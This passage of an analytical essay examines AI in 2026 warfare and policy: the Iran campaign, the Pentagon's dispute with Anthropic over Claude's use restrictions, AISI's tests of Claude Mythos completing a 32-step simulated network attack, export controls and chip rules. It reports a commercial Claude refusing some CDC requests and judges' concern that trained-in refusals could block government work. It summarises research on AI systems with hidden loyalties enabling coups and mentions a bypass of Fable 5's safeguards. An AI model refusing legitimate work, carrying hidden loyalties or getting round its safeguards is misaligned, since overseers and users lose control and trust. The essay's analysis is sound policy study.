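Scharre described the results of the Iran campaign in a Foreign Affairs essay, which CNAS excerpted as *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. It destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven American service members. When Scharre wrote in June, the Iranian government still held power and had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes.

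Some of the losses will be hard to replace. Iranian missiles struck five refuelling tankers and destroyed an E-3 Sentry, a radar aircraft that cost about $300 million. The United States has only 15 E-3s left, and their replacement is years away. Scharre estimates that the war also used up roughly half of America's Patriot missiles and between 50 and 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors, which destroy ballistic missiles at high altitude.

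His figures allow an estimate of the cost of defending against cheap drones. Suppose the defenders had fired one interceptor at each of Iran's 4,400 drones. The drones would have cost Iran $154 million at $35,000 each, or about $31 million at a lower estimate of $7,000 each.

| Interceptor | Approximate price | Cost of firing 4,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | $17.6 billion |
| Coyote | $125,000 | $550 million |
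| Merops | $15,000 | $66 million |

The defenders did not fire a Patriot at every drone, and a $4 million missile is worth firing if it saves a $300 million aircraft. The calculation mainly shows how much the cost of defence depends on having the right interceptor. With enough Merops, the defence might have cost less than the attack. Better AI would not have helped much without enough of these cheap interceptors.

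### Whether the American lead is narrowing

Scharre concludes that the United States no longer has a clear advantage in drones and AI, the two technologies that are changing warfare most, and will not be able to gain one. In the 1970s it took the lead in stealth and precision-guided weapons, which other countries could not easily copy. Cheap drones depend on parts from the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. The Pentagon plans to produce 340,000 by 2027, but its earlier Replicator programme aimed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems and delivered only hundreds.

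He describes the United States and China as essentially level in AI, because Chinese models are only a few months behind and Chinese companies use distillation to copy American advances. He expects China's armed forces to have models as good as those used against Iran within months, and every other armed force and militant group to get similar tools eventually. Keeping the best models private would slow their spread but not stop it.

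The same events can also support the view that the two campaigns showed American strength. The United States captured a foreign president and dominated Iran's skies, with seven Americans killed. Few if any other countries could have fought a campaign on that scale so far from home. Iran got some missiles and drones through to American bases, but it could not strike American cities as the United States struck targets in Iran. If the aim was to damage Iran's forces, 13,000 strikes must have achieved a good deal.

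Both views can be right. The United States still has far more military power than Iran, and most of it comes from aircraft, bases and trained people that took decades to acquire. Scharre argues that a weaker country can now easily make that power expensive to use. His claim that the United States and China are level in AI is less convincing, because he also thinks computing power will decide how widely armed forces can use AI, and the United States has much more of it than China.

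The war with Iran also shows that a state can win nearly every battle and still not get what it wants. Destroying most of the enemy's missiles and drones is not enough to reopen a strait by force, because shipping companies and their insurers may stay away if even a few remain, much as a few surviving nuclear warheads are enough to deter an attack. Better targeting can reduce the number of missiles and drones that survive, but it cannot force the enemy's government to accept defeat.

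### Why adoption matters more than invention

If AI models spread within months, an armed force gains more from adopting them quickly than from having them first. Scharre gives the example of aircraft carriers. Britain was the first to experiment with them, and its aircraft were among the most advanced. But it put the Royal Air Force, not the navy, in charge of naval aviation, and by the Second World War it had fallen behind Japan and the United States.

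He also cites Stephen Biddle, who studied land wars between 1956 and 1992 and found that the average technological gap between opponents was less than three years. Since most opponents had similar weapons, differences in how they used them often mattered more. This is good evidence about ordinary wars, but weaker evidence about the rapid-lead scenario, in which the gap would be much larger than average, as it was in the Gulf War.

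The Pentagon has tried to adopt AI faster. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, a board meets monthly to waive rules that slow adoption, and any official who refuses a request for data must explain why within seven days. About three million military and civilian staff can now use language models on the department's networks, and more than a million have done so. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), one official told The New York Times that the department had deployed a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

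These figures measure access more than military value. Someone who used a model once to format a memo counts as a user. In DefenseScoop (2026), Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser, says such models can help with tasks like filling out rigid forms and formatting talking points. This saves time but does not change how a brigade fights. Scharre thinks the hardest obstacles are cultural, because new weapons can threaten a service's sense of its purpose. His example is the US Navy, which resisted the change from sail to steam in the 19th century.

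Bureaucracies can be slow even to stop using a technology. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products in a memo dated 2 April, but the Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order of less than a page, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

### The limits of the evidence about ASI

The campaigns of 2026 cannot show whether ASI would give the United States a decisive military advantage. Claude, which was not an ASI, helped people use existing aircraft and missiles but did not invent new ones. Neither Venezuela nor Iran had nuclear weapons or AI comparable to America's, so the campaigns did not test American AI against a rival like China. Nor does Iran's survival prove that ASI would fail, since a system that could design cheap interceptors and run the factories to make them might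 have changed the result.

### The contract terms

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

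In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a contract that would make Claude available to it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every contract for AI services.

The Pentagon said that the uses Anthropic was worried about were already prohibited, but the two sides still could not agree. Surveillance seems to have been the harder problem. According to a New York Times report relayed by The Decoder, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who negotiated for the Pentagon, wanted permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data, including people's locations and browsing histories. The two sides also disagreed about whether existing law was adequate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that it was not written to address kinds of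 surveillance that AI makes possible. If the government can lawfully buy commercial data, a contract for all lawful uses would let it use Claude to analyse the data on a scale that human analysts never could.

### The government's measures and the courts

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If he refused, Hegseth said, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or it might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. That law lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

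The federal government defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). It had never applied the label to an American company before Anthropic. On 6 March the Pentagon gave its commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The military was still using Claude in the war with Iran at the time.

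Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. In Washington, the appeals court refused to do the same on 8 April, as China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026) reported. By then the Pentagon had reissued its removal order, setting a deadline of 29 September and no longer calling Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

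The order reached many contractors only in the summer. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. This was difficult because companies often build on other companies' software and may not know which parts rely on Claude. Within about a month the Air Force told contractors that they did not have to remove anything for the moment, but that the guidance could change again depending on the lawsuits. A Pentagon official told The New York Times that the change was temporary and that the requirement to remove Anthropic's products was absolute.

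The reversal came before either court had made its main ruling. On 27 August Judge Lin decided most of the California case in Anthropic's favour, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. Within a week a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). On 25 September the Washington appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. In October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported. However, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had been allowed to use the company's Mythos model.

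The Pentagon may therefore exclude Claude from its systems and from defence contracts, but the appeals court's ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. The ruling may not last. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

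### Each side's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the country fights. Hegseth pointed out that Raytheon does not tell the military how it may use the missiles it buys. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use in effect joins the chain of command, and a commander might discover this in the middle of a war. Michael also said the Pentagon had relied too heavily on one AI company.

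Amodei replied that the two restrictions concerned broad areas of use, not decisions about particular operations. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough to choose and kill targets without human control, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the terms were unacceptable. This is a reasonable answer to the comparison with Raytheon. A missile maker can test a missile for its one job and warn the buyer about conditions in which it fails, but a general-purpose model can do thousands of jobs, including some its maker thinks it does badly.

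The argument about reliability is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. If Claude became reliable enough, that objection to autonomous weapons would disappear, but surveillance could become more dangerous to the public because it worked better. Anthropic's objection to surveillance was a political judgement about what a democracy should allow, and people can fairly ask why a company should make it.

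The courts also considered whether Anthropic could sabotage the military's systems. Judge Lin found that the company has no access to Claude once it is running on a national security system, cannot see directly how the Pentagon uses it, and can enforce its restrictions only through the contract. The appeals court's majority emphasised that Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude itself. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design the model to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary. They had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought the law was about its actions rather than its motives.

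These findings are compatible because Anthropic cannot change a version of Claude that the military is already running, but it can shape the next one, and the military will want new versions often. A similar problem arose in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix it, and Judge Lin saw no sign of malice.

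But any developer could shape its next model in this way. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other models whose inner workings nobody fully understands. The fear of hidden restrictions is therefore a good reason to test every model carefully and have more than one supplier, but a much weaker reason to single out Anthropic. The Pentagon was always free to buy from someone else, as Judge Lin acknowledged. On 1 May it announced agreements with seven other AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to Dawn's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026). Since the Pentagon could replace Anthropic, it is hard to see why it also needed to threaten the company.

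Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If that is right, other AI companies will be more cautious about refusing the Pentagon anything.

### Who would control an American ASI

People who write about an American lead in ASI often treat the United States as a single actor. But in the dispute over Claude, Anthropic, the president, the defence secretary and two courts disagreed about who could decide what the model was used for. A similar disagreement over an ASI would be far more serious.

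The Pentagon was in a strong position against Anthropic partly because it had alternatives. By August, officials said that other models had replaced Claude Gov in close to 100 percent of the military systems that had used it. The Pentagon's position could be much weaker if one company had an ASI and its competitors were a year behind. A refusal by that company might leave the government without the most powerful weapon in the world. The company's unelected chief executive would then have enormous power, and the government would have a strong reason to use the Defense Production Act or seize the model.

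Government control would not remove the danger either. Katzke and Futerman's warning that ASI would make a coup much easier applies to officials as well as to companies. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed the help of many soldiers and officials, and the attempt could be stopped if enough of them refused. Advanced AI could do much of their work. Davidson and his colleagues are especially worried about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with loyalties that their developers have hidden, and small groups that have exclusive access to the best models.

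A coup is obviously unlawful, so a contract for all lawful uses does not permit one, but it would be difficult to detect in time. The executive branch's own lawyers are the first to decide what the law allows, and the company may be unable to see what its model is doing on a classified network. A soldier can refuse an illegal order and tell a member of Congress, but an AI system will do the same only if somebody has trained it to. The Pentagon regards a supplier's power to train refusals into a model as a security risk.

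If the company decides what the model refuses to do, it has a veto over the government, but if the president decides, the refusals may do little to stop a president who wants to break the law. Congress could write the rules itself and have independent inspectors check that the models follow them. That would address both Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives and Amodei's about outdated law. Davidson and his colleagues also want AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, and wider access to powerful models so that no small group has them to itself. But wider access would also give foreign spies more chances to steal the models.

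American institutions have some power to resist. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic 27 days after the government announced them, and she later ruled against the president and his defence secretary. Officers swear to defend the Constitution, and Congress controls military spending. Anyone planning a coup would also have to overcome rival companies with their own AI, if those companies were not too far behind.

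The courts may still be too slow. Judge Lin's main ruling came six months after the government's first measures, and the appeals court's almost seven months after, about as long as the average American lead over China in AI. The war with Iran ended long before either ruling. If an ASI could transform a country's military position within a year, a dispute over who was allowed to use it might end before the courts had finished with the case.

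Allies would have even less influence over the outcome. The restriction Anthropic fought to keep covered mass surveillance of Americans, so it would not have protected people in Germany or Japan. Allied governments cannot vote in American elections and would struggle to challenge a secret military contract in an American court. If a small group in Washington or at an AI company gained control of an American ASI, countries that depend on American protection would have to deal with that group whether or not they thought it was legitimate.

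## Restricted models: who may use Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

The Pentagon could replace Claude within months because other companies sold similar models. But when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, no other company had shown a model as good at hacking. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic claims that Mythos can find and exploit unknown flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser". Anthropic kept the model from the public and chose who could use it. Mythos is therefore a small, present-day test of whether exclusive access to an AI capability gives a state an advantage. OpenAI later restricted the hacking abilities of its own GPT-6 Astra.

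### A simulated attack on a company network

The most detailed independent tests of Mythos come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not measure whether it could get in.

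AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the April version, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. These samples are small enough that if the two versions were equally good and their 9 successes were distributed by chance, the newer one would get at least 6 of them about 18 percent of the time. The results on another simulated network, which includes the kind of equipment that controls industrial machinery, are better evidence of improvement. The April version could not complete the attack on that network, but the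 newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no staff looking for intruders and no defensive software, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. That matters a great deal because the model usually needs several tries. An attacker with a 30 percent chance of success per attempt would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. On a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders, who could then shut the attacker out.

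AISI concludes that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access to them. AISI does not know whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones. The results give hospitals and small water companies good reason to worry, but they are weak evidence about whether Mythos could attack a Chinese military network, and even weaker evidence about an isolated nuclear command system.

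### How Anthropic chose the users

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the aim is to give a head start to the people who defend the world's most important software.

In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives the White House's reasons as security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration was meanwhile drafting guidance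 to let federal agencies use Mythos, even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The White House had objected to a smaller expansion but had not issued an order. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, for a total of about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new organisations were in countries friendly to the United States, including Germany, France, Japan, India and Australia, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. CPO Magazine lists NATO, Samsung and South Korea's internet security agency among those that confirmed they were joining.

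President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models the same day. Under its voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify for the framework.

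### The export controls of June 2026

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government imposed a licence requirement anyway, under export-control law. It barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two models that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

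The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If so, the order did not deny Chinese hackers any of the abilities described in Amazon's report. But the evidence about weaker models comes from Anthropic's own tests, and officials may have feared that someone would find a more serious bypass.

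Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department cleared more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But Mythos 5 was at first restored only to American organisations that the government had approved, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Models* (2026). Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

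In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on the release of future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments. Anthropic had at first chosen its users on its own, but less than three months later it needed the government's agreement to give its best model to an ally.

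### OpenAI's restrictions

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model, and on 26 June the company released it only to partners that officials had approved. Sobhan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It limited Astra's full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Two days later, it began a wider release of a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic and OpenAI both now offer the public a powerful model while reserving its most dangerous abilities for users they trust. This lets them sell the model widely, but it depends on safeguards that Anthropic admits nobody can make perfect.

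### How allied governments responded

Britain was unusually well placed. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, received a newer version soon afterwards, and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). AISI's expertise probably gave Anthropic a good reason to share the models. But permission to test a model does not by itself allow a country to use it to protect its banks and power stations.

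Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU member states demanded access to Mythos after learning that it had found flaws in systems their banks and governments relied on. No European institution could see the findings, according to The Next Web. Anthropic agreed around the end of May to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the June order cut ENISA off too. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes how the European Commission then had to negotiate with the White House as well as the company. ENISA eventually received Mythos 5 for defensive use only, after what Techzine calls months of negotiations.

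Many European politicians called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch", and Fortune (2026) wrote that Washington had effectively used it for the first time. Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands said that frontier models were critical infrastructure and that their countries needed more control over them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a step towards normalising such cut-offs and proposed ways to increase Europe's digital autonomy.

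The legal scholar Théodore Christakis disagrees that the United States was deliberately using a kill switch against its allies. He has a good point, since the order was about a security flaw and Americans lost access to the models too. But Americans got Mythos 5 back first, and an ally planning its defences also has to consider what the United States can do, whatever officials intended in June.

Companies in allied countries were not guaranteed access to Mythos. Semafor reported that American officials were concerned that Anthropic had given the model to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a telecommunications provider in South Korea, a treaty ally that depends on American troops.

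### Repairing systems and attacking them

A defender with early access can find and repair flaws in its own software before anyone exploits them, but an attacker can use the model in much the same way to look for those flaws in other people's systems. The advantage therefore depends on who has the model first and how quickly repairs reach the computers that need them.

The first 50 or so Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organisations* (Tarre, 2026). Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to reporting them, confirming that they are real and fixing them, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. Every owner of an affected system then has to install the fix.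 Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone who has not installed it in more danger.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on speed. Suppose a flaw affects many systems, and each month their owners repair a fixed share of those still exposed. The table gives the share still exposed if attackers get a similar model after four or seven months.

| Share of remaining systems repaired each month | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
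|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 66 percent | 48 percent |
| 30 percent | 24 percent | 8 percent |
| 60 percent | 3 percent | 0.2 percent |

When repairs are slow, tripling their speed would help more than three extra months of exclusive access. In practice, repairs also tend to slow down over time, because careful owners act first and some equipment is very hard to update. For example, a hospital might leave an old scanner exposed for years.

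Much of this defensive benefit reaches people who never had the model. If a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in Linux, the fix protects servers in Beijing as well as Boston. Techzine reports that partners may also share their findings with regulators and security teams outside the programme. But a German bank that wrote its own payment software needs someone to examine that code, so European governments had good reason to ask for the model itself.

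Using Mythos to attack a rival would require more secrecy. An American intelligence agency that found a flaw in a common operating system could keep it secret and use it to spy on China, but American and allied computers would remain vulnerable to the same flaw. Only flaws in software that the rival alone uses avoid this conflict. The National Security Agency, which had access to Mythos, is responsible for both spying on foreign networks and protecting American ones. Outsiders cannot measure how much Mythos helped the agency spy because the agency would keep successful operations secret.

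### How long exclusivity lasts

Later in April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as the first version of Mythos that AISI reported on. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* concluded that the two models were at a similar level. Epoch AI thinks this is true only of an early version of Mythos Preview. It finds that the April version was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing ways to exploit flaws, but many of the tests were too easy to show the difference.

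After GPT-5.5, Anthropic was no longer the only company with such a model, but both companies are American, so the United States was still the only country with one. The best evidence on Chinese models is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, which compares two leading Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good as the best closed models of February on short cyber tasks, and about as good as a model from November 2025 on the longer simulated attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the 32-step attack. AISI estimates from these results that the leading open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

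A lag of 4 to 7 months after the announcement of Mythos Preview would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November 2026. This extrapolation could be too early, because AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made. But AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes tests in which two security companies found GLM-5.2 about level with leading American models.

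A reasonable estimate is thus that the United States alone has a given cyber ability for about half a year, and possibly longer for Mythos. The lead over the Chinese government may be shorter, since it could have better models than the ones Chinese companies publish.

Once an open-weight equivalent exists, no government can switch it off, and users can remove its safeguards. It may also be very cheap. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could run the Chinese model about 45 times for the cost of one run of the American model. A criminal willing to target any poorly defended company may prefer many cheap attempts to a few better ones.

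### Theft and distillation

A rival can steal or imitate a model instead of waiting for its own researchers to develop one. A trained model is a set of numbers in a computer file, so a hacker or disloyal employee could steal it by copying that file. The thief could then remove any safeguards and, with enough chips, run the model without Anthropic's knowledge. Switching off the original, as Anthropic did in June, would not affect the copy.

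An imitator can distill a stronger model using only its answers, without a break-in. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, calls distillation a major reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. He cites a 2023 Stanford experiment in which researchers spent $600 to produce a model that was good at following instructions. The $600 excludes the cost of training the Meta model they started from, so it understates the full cost of building the model.

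It is also hard to prove that distillation has occurred. Researchers at Graphistry, one of the companies that tested GLM-5.2, suggested that it might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The model's performance could also be due to the skill of Z.ai's researchers. Axios reported Graphistry's suggestion without confirming it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

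Restricting Mythos makes distillation harder, since an imitator cannot easily collect answers from a model that only about 200 organisations can use. But Fable 5, which is open to the public, uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Fable's safeguards block dangerous hacking answers but allow ordinary programming. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A Chinese developer might therefore gain some of Mythos' abilities, though probably not all, by training on Fable's harmless answers.

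Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaison officers in AI companies and to get exclusive access to breakthrough models before their public release. Exclusive access would delay distillation and give the armed forces time to adapt the models to their work, but it would also delay defensive work by allies and American companies unless they got access too. A few weeks of exclusive use would help little if the armed forces took as long to adopt the models as they took to remove Anthropic's products.

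### Why a short gap could still matter

A lead of half a year is worth more if AI is improving quickly. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a country 4 to 7 months ahead has models that can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its rival's can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks 4 to 11 times as long. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both beat the earlier trend, though AISI does not know whether they began a faster one. AISI's longest tasks are also too few and too easy to measure the newest models well.

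To gain anything lasting, the leader would have to use its advantage before the rival's models caught up. For example, it could repair its most important systems or plant hidden access in the rival's networks. That access might survive after the rival's models caught up, but the rival could then use them to search for it.

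## American chip controls: rivals denied, allies licensed

A rival that steals or imitates an American model still needs computing power to run it. A large data centre costs billions of dollars and needs advanced chips that only a few companies can make. Since 2022 the United States has used its control over those chips to hold China back, and at times it has tried to limit how many its partners could buy.

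### Why chips matter after a model has spread

Compute limits both the training of new models and the number of copies of a finished model that can run at the same time. Suppose two states have the same model, and each copy does the work of one engineer. One state has enough chips for a million copies and the other has enough for 100,000. The first has ten times as much AI labour, so it can search ten times as much software for flaws, or simulate ten times as many weapon designs, in the same time. If both used all their chips to train the same successor and the first state finished in 30 days, the second would need 300. If the second state had stolen the current model, it would therefore match the first in model quality only until the first finished training the successor.

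Ten times the labour would not necessarily produce ten times the results, because copies may duplicate each other's work or wait for the same physical test. If results grew with the square root of labour, for example, the first state would achieve only about three times as much. The advantage also depends on the military task. A cyber command can use as many copies as it can run, but a drone may need only a small model on its own chip, so a state with little compute could still build good drones.

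*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argued that China still had a persistent shortage of compute for inference, which means running trained models. The paper disputed the conclusion, which many people drew after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, that compute mattered less than they had thought.

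### From controls on China to caps on partners

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, then made slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers. BIS restricted those too in October 2023. It also extended the equipment controls to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies AI chips with data, to the controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim of the December rules as delaying China's advanced AI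 and impairing its domestic chip industry.

The researcher Haydn Belfield, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), sees the 2022 and 2023 rules as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime". Nuclear non-proliferation has inspectors, but the chip rules gave BIS no way to check where a chip went after it was sold.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended the controls to most of the world and sorted countries into three tiers:

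- Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits.
- Most other countries had national caps of roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years, with ways to apply for more. This tier included Israel and Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them at all.

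The rule also favoured companies from the top tier. As JD Supra explains, they could get authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. A Polish cloud company might therefore have faced limits in Poland that an American competitor could avoid. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that BIS gained leverage by restricting chips everywhere and then offering exemptions. To qualify, data-centre companies had to report where their chips were and plan how to limit Chinese equipment in their supply chains.

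Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule, which was never enforced. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the withdrawal left the underlying export-control law intact. The government used that law against Anthropic's finished models a year later.

The administration preferred to sell to its partners. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "full-stack" exports to allies and stronger enforcement against rivals, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). An executive order that month created the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models and applications. The diffusion rule would have given Washington influence by rationing chips. The exports programme could also give it influence, because a country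 whose ministries and hospitals run on an American package cannot easily switch to another supplier.

### The H200 decisions

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip about 18 months behind the company's best, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The next month BIS began to consider such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* reported. BIS required an independent laboratory to test every shipment and required buyers to screen remote users.

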